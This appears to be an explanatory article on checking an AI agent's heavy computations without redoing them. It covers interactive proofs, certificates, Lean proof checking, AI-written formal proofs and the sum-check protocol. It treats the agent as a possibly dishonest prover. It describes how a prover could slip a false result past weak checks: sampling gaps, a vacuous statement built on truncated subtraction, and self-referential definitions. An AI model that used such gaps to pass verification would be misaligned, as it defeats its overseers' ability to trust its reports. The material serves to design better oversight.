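# Succinct verification: checking an agent's heavy computations and derivations without redoing them

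## What it means to check a result without redoing the work

Verifiable computation is the branch of computer science that studies how a weak computer can check the result of a powerful, untrusted computer's long computation without repeating it. Checking the work of AI agents is a new use for it. Suppose a power company asks an agent whether a new control program for its grid is safe. The agent simulates a million scenarios of storms and failed lines, each taking one processor-hour, and reports that none ends in a blackout. Repeating the work on the company engineer's eight-core laptop would take about 14 years. The engineer can take the agent's word for it, or she can demand extra data or replies to questions of her choosing, which the laptop can test quickly and which the agent would almost certainly fail to supply if its report were false.

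Computer scientists worked on this problem long before there were agents to check. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and separately László Babai, introduced interactive proofs, in which the checker puts random questions to the party that did the work. Theorists later proved that interactive proofs can verify the answer to any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory (IP = PSPACE). In *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time*, Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991) applied the theory to checking computations, and imagined one reliable PC monitoring "a herd of supercomputers" with untested hardware and unreliable software. The PCP theorem followed in 1992. It states that any proof can be rewritten so that a few queries suffice to check it, as Quanta Magazine's *How Computer Scientists Learned to Reinvent the Proof* explains. Later, for delegation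 to untrusted servers, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017; first version 2008) sought protocols in *Delegating Computation* in which the party doing the work is efficient too, since earlier interactive proofs had required an infeasible amount of computation from that party.

### The parties and the guarantee

The prover is the party that did the work and must convince the verifier of the result. In the example, the prover is the agent or whoever runs it. The verifier, here the engineer with her laptop, has less computing power and checks the claim. The statement is the exact claim being proved, in this case "simulator F, run on the scenario list x, reports y = 0 blackouts."

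A witness is extra data that makes a statement checkable. If the agent had reported that some scenario ends in a blackout, the number of that scenario would be a good witness, because the engineer could run that one case in an hour. The report of no blackouts has no obvious short witness. The agent could hand over the complete record of all million runs, but the laptop would have to go through every step to check it, which is about as much work as the simulation. Much of the theory exists to deal with statements like this.

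Two properties define a sound check. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true statement gets it accepted. Soundness means that a false statement gets past the verifier with at most a small, stated probability, the soundness error, whatever the prover does. Thaler (2022), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, a standard textbook, puts this in symbols for a function F, an input x and a claimed output y:

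- if y = F(x), then Pr[the verifier accepts the honest prover] ≥ 1 − δc;
- if y ≠ F(x), then Pr[the verifier accepts] ≤ δs for every strategy of the prover.

The probability here is taken over the verifier's random choices and doesn't depend on how often provers lie. So δs is different from the chance that an accepted answer is wrong. If a prover submits only false statements, the verifier will accept few of them, but every statement it accepts will be false.

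Theorists usually ask only that both errors be at most 1/3, which sounds far too weak for a power grid. Repetition repairs it. The protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues has perfect completeness (δc = 0) and a soundness error of 1/2, so a cheat survives one round as often as a coin lands heads. Let the verifier run the protocol 40 times in sequence, with fresh random choices each time, and accept only if every round passes. A false statement then survives with probability at most

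(1/2)⁴⁰ = 1/1,099,511,627,776 ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹³,

or about one in a trillion. The cost has grown by a factor of 40, and the honest prover risks nothing, since it passes every round. One in a trillion may still be too much if the prover can try again after each rejection: with a billion attempts, the chance that at least one gets through rises to about one in a thousand. Cryptographers therefore aim much lower, and Thaler gives 2⁻¹²⁸ as a typical target.

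Soundness has a stronger and a weaker form. Statistical soundness holds against a prover with unlimited computing power. Computational soundness holds only against a prover that cannot break some cryptographic assumption, and a protocol with this weaker guarantee is called an argument rather than a proof. Convincing "proofs" of false statements may well exist for an argument, but finding one would take an impractical amount of computation. Accepting the weaker guarantee makes much more possible, such as proofs that consist of a single short message, but the engineer must believe the assumption holds against this particular prover.

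### Three costs

A proof is succinct when it is much shorter than the computation and takes much less time to check than the computation does to run. A filled-in puzzle grid is easier to check than to solve, but that doesn't make it succinct, because the checker still has to read all of it. *Verifying computations without reexecuting them* (Walfish and Blumberg, 2015) points out that a verifier of delegated work has to do far less than that, which randomness makes possible.

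Whether a method is worth using depends on its prover overhead, proof size and verifier time. Prover overhead is the computing time needed to produce the proof divided by the computing time for the computation alone. At an overhead of 10, the agent's million processor-hours become ten million. At 1,000 they become a billion, and the company would do better to buy a thousand independent re-runs. High overhead long made these methods impractical. Thaler estimates that a naive implementation of the early theory would have taken trillions of years to produce a proof, even for very short computations. By 2015 the best prover in Walfish and Blumberg's survey had an overhead of 10 to 100, but only for certain highly regular computations.

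Proof size is how much data the prover sends, over all rounds if there are several. Verifier time is the time spent checking, and it should include any preparation the verifier must do beforehand. In the systems covered by that survey, this preparation was the largest part of the verifier's work.

In theory, the verifier's share of the work can be very small. Goldwasser and colleagues aimed for a verifier whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the input but only with a power of the logarithm of the size of the computation. A million processor-hours at a billion steps per second is 3.6 × 10¹⁸ steps, a number whose base-2 logarithm is about 62. Babai and colleagues note that even the logarithm of the number of particles in the visible universe is under 300.

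### A dishonest prover is worse than a faulty one

More simply, the engineer could rerun a random sample of the scenarios and compare the results. This works well against ordinary faults. If a hardware defect had corrupted 1% of the million results, 100 random reruns would expose it with probability 63%, and 500 with probability 99%.

Now suppose that exactly one scenario ends in a blackout and the agent reports it as safe. The engineer's 500 re-runs have a 1 in 2,000 chance of including that scenario. To have an even chance of catching the error, the engineer must redo half the work. A random fault is unlikely to affect that one result, but a prover that gains from a clean report has every reason to falsify it and leave the other 999,999 alone. Walfish and Blumberg note that auditing a small sample assumes that wrong outputs, if they occur, are fairly frequent.

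Long chains of dependent steps are even harder to check by sampling. If the agent changes one number early in a calculation and does the rest correctly, the final answer is wrong even though every later step follows from the one before it. A verifier who re-runs a thousand of those later steps will find no error.

Dishonest provers exist in practice. Volunteer computing projects split large scientific computations among strangers' home computers, and Setty, Blumberg and Walfish (2011), in *Toward practical and unconditional verification of remote computations*, note that some volunteers return wrong answers. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a volunteer in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence who claims that a chunk of radio data contains no signal. Such a lie takes no effort, and a spot check will probably miss it.

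Another problem with running the whole computation on several machines is that they may fail together. Cloud platforms tend to use the same hardware and software throughout, and Babai and colleagues observed that a systematic error in an implementation will recur when someone repeats the computation. A proof-based check specifies correct behaviour and rejects everything else, so nobody has to predict how things will go wrong, and the same check covers a failing disk and deliberate fraud.

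### Three tools

A single false entry is hard to find by random checks because it affects only one place in the record of the computation. Most methods that catch it rewrite the record so that changing one entry changes almost everything, and a check at a random place will then probably reveal the error. Encoding the record as polynomials over a finite field has this effect.

A finite field is a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply, and divide by anything but zero. The simplest kind consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, where every result is replaced by its remainder after division by p. With p = 17, 2·3² + 4 gives 22, which becomes 5. With p = 5, 3·2 gives 6, which becomes 1, so dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 2. To compute 4/3, one therefore multiplies 4 by 2 to get 8, which becomes 3. All arithmetic is exact, and every result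 stays below p.

Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree on at most d points, because their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d, which has at most d roots. For example, with p = 17, the difference between x² + 2 and 3x is x² − 3x + 2 = (x − 1)(x − 2), so they agree at x = 1 and x = 2 and differ at the other 15 points. A verifier who compares them at one random point tells them apart with probability 15/17. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma gives the matching bound for several variables, which is that two different polynomials of total degree at most d agree on at most a fraction d/p of all points.

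Suppose the million simulation results are the coefficients of a polynomial modulo the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, as in the fingerprints Thaler describes. If one result changes, the new polynomial agrees with the old one on at most a million of some 2.3 × 10¹⁸ points. Comparing the polynomials at one random point therefore misses the change with probability below one in two trillion, while comparing one random entry in the lists would miss it almost every time. This comparison can only tell two lists apart, and the engineer has no correct list to compare with. The protocols that build on it use the same fact about polynomials to test the prover's record against the rules of the computation.

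The prover must not know the point in advance. If the agent knew that the test would fall on x = 2, it could pass off 3x as x² + 2 undetected. It therefore has to fix its data first, usually with a cryptographic hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short value. The most important property here is collision resistance, which means that two inputs with the same hash exist but are infeasible to find. The widely used function SHA-256, for example, maps "hello" to a string of 64 hexadecimal digits that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" to one that begins 185f8db3. The agent sends the hash of its record, the engineer then picks her random point, and the agent can no longer swap the record for another one without finding a collision. This guarantee assumes that the prover's computing power is limited, so a protocol that relies on it has only computational soundness.

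### What the statement leaves out

A proof covers only the statement it names. If the simulator F has the wrong capacity for one transmission line, a valid proof shows only that F, with that error, reported no blackouts. Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues (2022), in *State of the Art Report*, a survey of verified computation, distinguish on this basis between program verification, which compares a program with a specification of what it should do, and verifiable computation, which takes the program as given and checks only whether the prover's output is consistent with it. The input matters just as much, because a valid proof about a scenario list that omits the worst storms does not answer the engineer's question. Babai and colleagues met a version of this problem in mathematics, where a correct proof might belong to a "slightly modified (and therefore irrelevant) theorem". Their checker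 reads too little to detect a small alteration, so they require the theorem to be written in an error-correcting code, a redundant format in which small alterations do not turn one valid theorem into another.

How precisely a statement can be specified depends on the kind of derivation behind it. A program run is the clearest case. The verifier needs the program, the input (or a fingerprint of it) and the claimed output, which together define exactly what "correct" means.

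A formal mathematical proof is a list of steps, each following from earlier ones by fixed rules. Babai and colleagues treated it as a special case of a program run, since a program can check the steps, and their theorem covers both. They had in mind proofs too long for any one reader, such as the classification of the finite simple groups, then spread over an estimated 15,000 pages. Formal proofs still deserve separate treatment in practice, because the proof is already a witness, often one that an ordinary computer can check in full. The difficulty is then in the theorem's statement, which must spell out all its definitions and axioms. A person must read it to see whether it expresses what was meant.

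A proof can only partly check reasoning that rests on judgement or outside data. Suppose the agent goes on to recommend that the company switch to the new control program, because experienced operators would find the remaining risk acceptable and a weather database shows that severe storms are rare. Neither the operators' judgement nor the weather has a formula that the verifier could write into a statement. Complexity theorists call such a source an oracle, which Woodcock and colleagues define as a black box that solves certain problems in a single step. A proof can establish that the recommendation follows from the answers the agent says it received, but not that the operators would really give those answers or that the database is right. Somebody therefore has to put at least some of the questions to the source itself. Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human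 judge, is one attempt to keep the number of such questions small.

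## Certificates and machine-checked proofs

Some answers can be checked quickly without a separate proof. In 2020 a team of researchers factored RSA-250, a 250-digit number from an old cryptographic challenge, after about 2,700 core-years of computing. Anyone can check the two factors with a single multiplication, which takes a laptop far less than a second. Similarly, finding values that make a logical formula over true-or-false variables true may take days, but checking them by substitution takes a moment.

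A claim that a plan is the best possible is harder to check, because it covers all the alternatives too. Linear programming, which maximises a linear quantity under linear limits, has a remedy. Suppose the power company earns 3 per unit on the output x of one generator and 2 per unit on the output y of another. The first generator can produce at most 3 units, and the line that both share carries at most 4. An agent claims that x = 3, y = 1 is the best plan, with a profit of 11. The plan shows that 11 is attainable. To show that nothing beats it, the agent supplies two multipliers, 2 for the line and 1 for the generator. Adding the two limits with these weights gives

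2(x + y) + x ≤ 2·4 + 3, that is, 3x + 2y ≤ 11,

so no permitted plan earns more. The multipliers are a solution to a second linear programme, the dual, and the duality theorem guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a best plan does. Even with a million variables, the engineer only has to go through the data once, multiplying and adding.

On input x, a certifying algorithm returns an answer y and a witness w, and a separate, much simpler checker accepts (x, y, w) only if w proves that y is right for x. Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher adopted the idea for LEDA, their library of algorithms, after an incident in the 1990s. A user sent them a network and a drawing of it in which no lines crossed, but their program reported that no such drawing existed. The later version returns a drawing if one exists. Otherwise, it identifies a part of the network with one of two forbidden shapes, at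 least one of which occurs in every network that cannot be drawn without crossings. The program may still contain bugs, but a user who runs the checker will not accept a wrong answer because of them.

### Checking a matrix product with one random vector

Some answers can be checked without a witness. Suppose an agent multiplies two n × n matrices A and B and reports the product C. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a check that takes much less computation than multiplying the matrices again. The verifier picks a random vector r, computes Br, multiplies the result by A, and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C = AB, the two vectors agree for every r. The verifier computes Br first because A(Br) then takes only two matrix-vector multiplications, while (AB)r would require multiplying A by B.

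If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the agent instead reports a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. With r = (1, 1), the verifier computes Br = (11, 15) and A(Br) = (41, 93), but Cr = (41, 94), so it detects the error. With r = (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr both equal (19, 43), and the verifier misses the error because the zero in r multiplies the column of C that contains it.

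To see how often this happens, let the entries of r be independent, uniformly random elements of a finite field with p elements. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has at least one nonzero entry, say dᵢⱼ in row i and column j. The test misses the error only if Dr = 0, which in row i means

dᵢ₁r₁ + dᵢ₂r₂ + … + dᵢₙrₙ = 0.

If every entry of r except rⱼ is fixed, exactly one value of rⱼ solves the equation, because dᵢⱼ is not zero and we can divide by it. A random rⱼ takes that value with probability 1/p, so a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p. For p = 2⁶¹ − 1, that is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹. If the entries of r are only 0 or 1, the same argument gives a bound of 1/2, and the verifier has to repeat the test to lower it.

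For n = 10,000, multiplying a matrix by a vector takes n² = 10⁸ multiplications of numbers. The check does this three times, for a total of 3 × 10⁸, while computing the full product by the schoolbook method takes n³ = 10¹². At a billion multiplications per second, the check takes 0.3 seconds and the full product about 17 minutes. Faster methods for the product narrow this gap but don't close it, and the checker does only one multiplication for each entry it reads. A spot check would almost always miss one wrong entry among the 100 million in C, but for this check such an error is no harder to catch than a matrix that is wrong throughout.

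### A certificate of 200 terabytes

Checking a certificate can also take as much computation as the search that produced it. A solver can prove that a formula has a solution by showing one. To prove that there is none, it has to rule out every possible assignment, and nobody knows how to do this with a short proof for every formula. Most complexity theorists believe that it can't be done (that is, that NP ≠ coNP).

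In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled whether one can colour the numbers 1, 2, 3, … red and blue so that no Pythagorean triple (whole numbers with a² + b² = c²) has a single colour. They turned the question into a formula in which the variable xₖ is true if k is red. For example, the triple 3, 4, 5 contributes the clauses (x₃ or x₄ or x₅) and (not x₃ or not x₄ or not x₅). Such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824, and it fits into less than a kilobyte. There is none for the numbers up to 7,825, and the proof takes up almost 200 terabytes.

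A proof that a formula is unsatisfiable can be written as a long list of new clauses, each of which the checker can justify from the clauses before it. To test a new clause, the checker assumes that it is false and follows the forced consequences until they contradict each other. Take the four clauses (a or b), (a or not b), (not a or b) and (not a or not b). The proof first adds the clause "a". If a were false, the first clause would force b to be true and the second would force b to be false, so the new clause is justified. With a true, the third clause forces b to be true and the fourth forces b to be false, so no assignment satisfies the formula. The formats that solvers use in practice also allow adding some clauses that do not follow from the earlier ones, provided that they cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

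Finding the 200-terabyte proof took 800 processor cores about two days, or some 38,000 core-hours. Heule and his colleagues also released a 68-gigabyte file from which others can rebuild the proof, but rebuilding and checking it takes around 30,000 core-hours, so the verifier saves very little work. But the verifier can trust a much smaller program, because a checker only has to follow forced consequences, while a modern solver is large and heavily optimised. In 2017 Luís Cruz-Filipe, João Marques-Silva and Peter Schneider-Kamp checked the Pythagorean proof with a program that they had derived from a machine-checked proof of its own correctness.

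### How Lean checks a proof

Most mathematics needs a richer language than true-or-false variables. In a proof assistant, people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, and the program checks every step. The AI-written proofs described below use Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura began developing in 2013. Most work in Lean builds on Mathlib, a large library of formal mathematics that volunteers maintain.

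In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. So if h is such a function and p is a proof of P, the expression "h p" is a proof of Q. To check it, Lean looks up the type of h, confirms that p is a proof of P, as h requires, and assigns the type Q to the whole expression. A long proof is a large expression built in this way, and a program called the kernel checks it piece by piece.

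The kernel is small, a few thousand lines of code, and the validity of a proof depends on it alone. Users rarely write these large expressions themselves. They call tactics, which are programs that search for a proof and assemble the expression. A faulty tactic can at worst produce an expression that the kernel rejects. Likewise, an AI system that writes Lean can try any approach without needing to be trusted, because the kernel checks the result.

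Checking a formal proof takes at least as long as reading it, since a single bad step could support a false theorem. It can take longer, because some steps require calculation. A user can prove that 37 is less than 38 by having Lean run a decision procedure, and the same method with larger numbers gives a proof that is short to write but slow to check. Checking still takes far less computation than finding a proof, because the kernel doesn't have to process the failed attempts. But the work grows with the length of the derivation, so a formal proof is not succinct in the strict sense.

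### Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993. Two months into the review, a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took a year to repair. The proof published in 1995 was 129 pages long. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had written the first complete machine-checked version.

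Dozens of Claude agents wrote a Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days, using about six billion output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved some 30,300 intermediate theorems, about 29,500 of which are used in the final proof. The people involved supplied the one-line statement of the goal and occasional advice on priorities. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a five-year project to formalise a more modern proof of the theorem, compiled the code and ran an independent checking tool on it. "It checks out", he writes in Xena's *FLT* (2026), though he adds that the result is essentially nothing new mathematically, since he was already 99.9% sure of the theorem. The theorem is a good test of the method because its truth was never much in doubt.

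Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* includes an update, written by Claude, that reports a measured time of 5 hours and 52 minutes for a clean build of the proof on 96 cores with 512 GiB of memory. That is about 560 core-hours, so an eight-core laptop with enough memory would need about 70 hours. The build also runs the tactics that produce the proof expressions, so the kernel's checking accounts for only part of this time.

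Six hours is much less than the 11 days that dozens of agents worked, or the months that experts spent on Wiles's manuscript, but it is a long time for a theorem that can be stated in one line. The proof is also longer than it has to be. By Claude's own account, about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are copied verbatim from elsewhere in the project, and 31% of the bytes are generated preambles. Xena reports that the proof takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, though it has only five to six times as many lines. A prover whose only goal is an accepted proof has little reason to keep it short, and everyone who checks the proof spends more time as a result.

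The agents had divided the work into separate theorems on a shared platform, which marked a theorem "proved" once Lean accepted its proof on the assumption that the theorems it relied on were true. That was enough to coordinate the work, but if theorem X relied on Y and Y relied on X, both could be marked proved without either having a real proof. After the last theorem was marked proved, the team therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and then built them as a single project, which rules out such circularity. Anthropic also set the build to fail if it contained a "sorry", the Lean keyword that stands in for a missing proof, or any axiom beyond Lean's standard three.

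The agents reviewed one another's intermediate statements and made mistakes. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma because it had argued a case instead of computing it, and another found the counterexample. If nobody had noticed, the agents would probably have wasted effort trying to prove the lemma. The final theorem did not depend on the quality of these reviews.

The check on the Fermat proof did depend on Lean's kernel. A few days after the announcement, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean accepting a tiny bogus proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since patched it. A second, independently written checker protects against such bugs, because a false proof then has to get past both programs. Anthropic had run the Fermat proof through nanoda, a reimplementation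 of the kernel in the programming language Rust, which accepted every declaration.

### Results without a formal proof

Most AI-written mathematics has not yet been machine-checked. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems and that most results took about three hours of computing each. About 42% of the main results have been formalised in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI says that some of the unformalised results could contain issues.

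Errors surfaced within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated one argument and affected two related papers, as Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* notes. It revised 14 more to repair proofs, hypotheses and citations. A tired referee can easily miss a sign error, but a kernel catches it as long as the formal proof follows the written argument. Hundreds of papers are arriving at once, and the mathematicians who read the unformalised ones are checking the proofs by hand.

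Writing a formal proof can take much less time than finding the argument. In September OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid motion. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the model took about 88 hours to develop the argument and 17 more to formalise and verify it, which added about a fifth to the time. For an earlier release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model formalised all ten results. A buyer of mathematical work from an AI system could reasonably ask for a Lean proof before reading the paper, at least in areas where Mathlib already has the necessary definitions.

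### What a person still has to read

The kernel cannot judge whether a formal statement means what its author intended, and a mismatch is easy to overlook. Suppose the power company asks for a formal proof that its grid always has enough capacity, and the agent proves

capacity − demand ≥ 0

for every scenario, with both quantities given as natural numbers (0, 1, 2, …). In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The theorem is therefore true of every grid, including one with a capacity of 3 and a demand of 5. The proof is valid, and it says nothing about blackouts. Writing demand ≤ capacity instead would have expressed what the company meant.

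Solvers can evade open-ended questions in a different way. The manual for Lean's *Comparator*, a tool that judges Lean proofs, gives the example of a challenge meant to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The solver must fill in a statement S and prove that the Riemann hypothesis holds exactly when S does. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a solver can define S as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial because every statement is equivalent to itself. The manual therefore requires an additional check, possibly by a human, whenever the solver supplies a definition.

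When the verifier fixes the whole statement beforehand, Comparator automates much of the remaining work. The verifier writes a file containing the theorem with "sorry" in place of a proof, and the prover submits another with a real proof. The tool confirms that the two statements, and all the definitions they use, are identical. It then checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and rechecks the whole submission with the kernel. It does this in a sandbox, because compiling a Lean file can run code that its author wrote. According to the manual, verifiers should not compile a suspect submission beforehand, because doing so might alter their own file and therefore the theorem used for the comparison.

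The Fermat proof was a favourable case for this kind of check because its statement uses only positive integers, addition and powers. A reader can read the statement in a minute, and the thousands of definitions deeper in the proof can't weaken it. Those definitions do matter to anyone who wants to reuse parts of the proof. The project contains theorems named after Ribet, Mazur and other mathematicians, but they are restricted versions that suffice for this one argument. Anthropic quotes a warning in the project's documentation that none "should be cited as a formalisation of the general classical theorem".

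The statements of other results depend on far more definitions. OpenAI's October release includes a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, and stating that result requires definitions of complex varieties, their cohomology and the algebraic cycles on them. If any of these definitions is wrong, the proof could be valid but prove a different theorem. Reading the definitions is still much less work than reading the proof, but it requires an expert and can't be left to a kernel.

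### Shortening a formal proof

Everyone who wants to check the Fermat proof independently has to repeat the hundreds of core-hours of computation. In principle, one party could run the kernel once and attach a SNARK, a single short cryptographic message that lets others confirm within moments that the kernel accepted the proof. A later section explains how SNARKs work.

In 2024, Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh presented zkPi, the first such system for Lean. Their main aim was secrecy. The owner of a secret program, for example, might want to show that it is safe without publishing a safety proof that reveals the source code. The system's output is also short. The hard part is translating Lean's type rules into equations that a SNARK can handle. In tests, zkPi succeeded within 4.5 minutes per theorem for 57.9% of the theorems in Lean's standard library but only 14.1% of those in Mathlib.

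At those rates, it is far from handling the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which consists of 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas. At 4.5 minutes each, these would take nearly five years on one machine, and most of Mathlib's theorems did not finish within 4.5 minutes. Somebody would also have to combine the resulting half a million short proofs into one.

Related systems for logical formulas hide the proof without shortening it. ZKUNSAT, from 2022, lets a prover show that a formula has no solution while keeping the derivation secret, but the data the two parties exchange grows with the derivation's length. ZKSMT extended the approach in 2024 to formulas that include arithmetic and other theories. With either system, the length of a 200-terabyte proof would still burden the verifier.

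Another possibility is to prove the entire run of an existing checker such as nanoda with a general system for arbitrary programs, which avoids designing special equations for Lean. The computing time then depends on the prover's overhead. If proving takes 1,000 times as much computation as running the checker, a proof for a computation as large as the 560-core-hour Fermat build would take about 64 years on one core, or about four weeks on 840 cores. In computing time alone, this is worthwhile only if at least a thousand people would otherwise run the check themselves.

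## Checking a computation by questioning the prover: the sum-check protocol

A written proof that something never happens can be very long, as the 200-terabyte Pythagorean certificate shows. An interactive proof replaces the long document with a conversation in which each answer reduces the prover's claim to a smaller one, until the verifier can check the remaining claim itself. In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan presented the sum-check protocol, on which most later protocols of this kind build. It checks the sum of a polynomial's values over a huge number of points, so to use it, one must first turn the question into such a sum.

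### Turning logic and data into polynomials

Suppose a grid has three lines, and the variables a, b and c are 1 if the corresponding line has failed and 0 if it works. A blackout occurs if line a fails together with at least one of the others, that is, if "a and (b or c)" is true. Arithmetisation rewrites this condition as a polynomial with the same values. "y and z" becomes the product yz, which is 1 only if both are 1. "Not y" becomes 1 − y, and "y or z" becomes y + z − yz. The blackout condition is then

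a(b + c − bc).

Adding its values over all eight combinations of 0 and 1 gives 3, the number of combinations that cause a blackout. With 20 lines there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. The claim that none of them causes a blackout has no obvious short witness, but it is equivalent to the claim that a sum of about a million terms equals 0. The arithmetic takes place in a finite field whose number of elements, p, must exceed the number of terms in the sum. Otherwise a count of exactly p blackouts would equal zero in the field.

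The polynomial also has values at points that don't correspond to any possible state of the grid, such as a = 2, b = 3, c = 6. The verifier will ask about points like these.

A table of data can become a polynomial too. Suppose one generator sells 5 units of power at a price of 3, and another sells 9 units at a price of 4. Each number gets a two-bit address, in which the first bit stands for the generator and the second for price (0) or quantity (1):

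f(0,0) = 3, f(0,1) = 5, f(1,0) = 4, f(1,1) = 9.

Exactly one polynomial has these values at the four addresses and contains no variable to a power above 1. It is the multilinear extension of the table. For a table with v-bit addresses, the formula is

f̃(x₁, …, xᵥ) = Σ_w f(w) · Π_i (xᵢwᵢ + (1 − xᵢ)(1 − wᵢ)),

where w runs over all 2ᵛ addresses. The product equals 1 at the address w and 0 at every other address, so each entry counts only at its own. For the four numbers above, the formula simplifies to

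f̃(x₁, x₂) = 3 + x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₁x₂.

Changing the 9 to a 10 makes the last coefficient 4. In the field of 101 elements, the old and new polynomials differ wherever neither x₁ nor x₂ is 0, which is 98% of all points. The extensions of two different tables with a million entries have total degree at most 20, so by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma they agree on at most a fraction 20/p of all points.

### The protocol round by round

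The prover claims that the values of a polynomial g in v variables sum to H over all 2ᵛ ways of setting each variable to 0 or 1. The protocol has one round for each variable.

1. The prover sends a polynomial g₁(X) in one variable. It should be the sum of g(X, x₂, …, xᵥ) over all 0–1 values of x₂, …, xᵥ.
2. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = H and that the degree of g₁ is no higher than the degree of g in its first variable. It then picks a random field element r₁, the challenge, and sends it to the prover.
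3. In each later round j, the prover sends gⱼ(X), which should be the sum of g(r₁, …, rⱼ₋₁, X, xⱼ₊₁, …, xᵥ) over the variables that remain. The verifier checks the degree and that gⱼ(0) + gⱼ(1) = gⱼ₋₁(rⱼ₋₁), and picks a new challenge rⱼ.
4. At the end, the verifier computes g(r₁, …, rᵥ) itself and accepts only if the result equals gᵥ(rᵥ).

For example, in the field of 101 elements, the values of g(a, b, c) = 2a³ + ac + bc at the eight inputs where each variable is 0 or 1 add up to 12. For the first message, the prover keeps a as a variable and sums over the four combinations of b and c, which gives 8a³ + 2a + 1. If the challenges are 2, 3 and 6, the exchange goes as follows.

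| Round | Prover's message | Verifier's check | Challenge | Value at the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8a³ + 2a + 1 | 1 + 11 = 12 | a = 2 | 69 |
| 2 | 34 + b | 34 + 35 = 69 | b = 3 | 37 |
| 3 | 16 + 5c | 16 + 21 = 37 | c = 6 | 46 |

The verifier then computes g(2, 3, 6) = 16 + 12 + 18 = 46 and accepts.

The protocol saves no work on a sum of eight terms. But if g has 20 variables and degree at most 3 in each, the prover sends 20 polynomials with four coefficients each. The verifier then handles 80 numbers and evaluates g once, instead of adding up about a million terms.

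If g is itself a multilinear extension, or a product of a few of them, the prover's work can also be modest, only a small multiple of the work of computing the sum. The prover keeps a table of values for each extension. After a challenge r, it replaces each pair of entries with (1 − r) times the entry whose next address bit is 0 plus r times the entry whose next bit is 1. This halves the table in every round, so for a table that starts with a million entries, the prover processes about two million in total.

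### Where a false claim has to go

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 13. It can't send the correct first message, because 1 + 11 is 12 and the verifier would reject. It must send another polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 13, for example 8a³ + 3a + 1. At the challenge a = 2 this gives 71, while the correct value is 69. The prover must then justify 71 with another false polynomial.

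| Round | False message | Verifier's check | Challenge | Claimed value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8a³ + 3a + 1 | 1 + 12 = 13 | a = 2 | 71 | 69 |
| 2 | 35 + b | 35 + 36 = 71 | b = 3 | 38 | 37 |
| 3 | 16 + 6c | 16 + 22 = 38 | c = 6 | 52 | 46 |

All three checks pass, but the verifier computes g(2, 3, 6) = 46, compares it with 52 and rejects. Without this last evaluation, a prover could get false claims accepted. MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) give a smaller example, using the polynomial x₁ + x₂ over a field of seven elements, in which a prover sends 4x in the second round instead of 5 + x and passes every check except the final one.

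The prover can escape only if a false polynomial and the correct one happen to have the same value at the challenge. The claim that remains is then true, and the prover can answer honestly from there on. In the first round, both polynomials have degree at most 3, so they agree on at most 3 of the 101 possible challenges. In the second and third rounds the degree is at most 1, and they agree on at most one challenge each. The chance that the prover escapes in any round is therefore at most

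3/101 + 1/101 + 1/101 = 5/101,

or about 5%. In general, the bound is the sum of the degrees of g in its variables divided by the size of the field. With a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, the same lie would succeed with probability below 1.5 × 10⁻³⁸. This holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power, so the soundness is statistical.

The derivation depends on two details of the protocol, one of which is the degree check. Without it, the prover could send 8a³ + 2a + 1 + (1 − a¹⁰⁰). In the field of 101 elements, a¹⁰⁰ equals 1 for every a except 0, so this polynomial differs from the correct one only at a = 0. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 13, and the prover would escape detection with probability 100/101.

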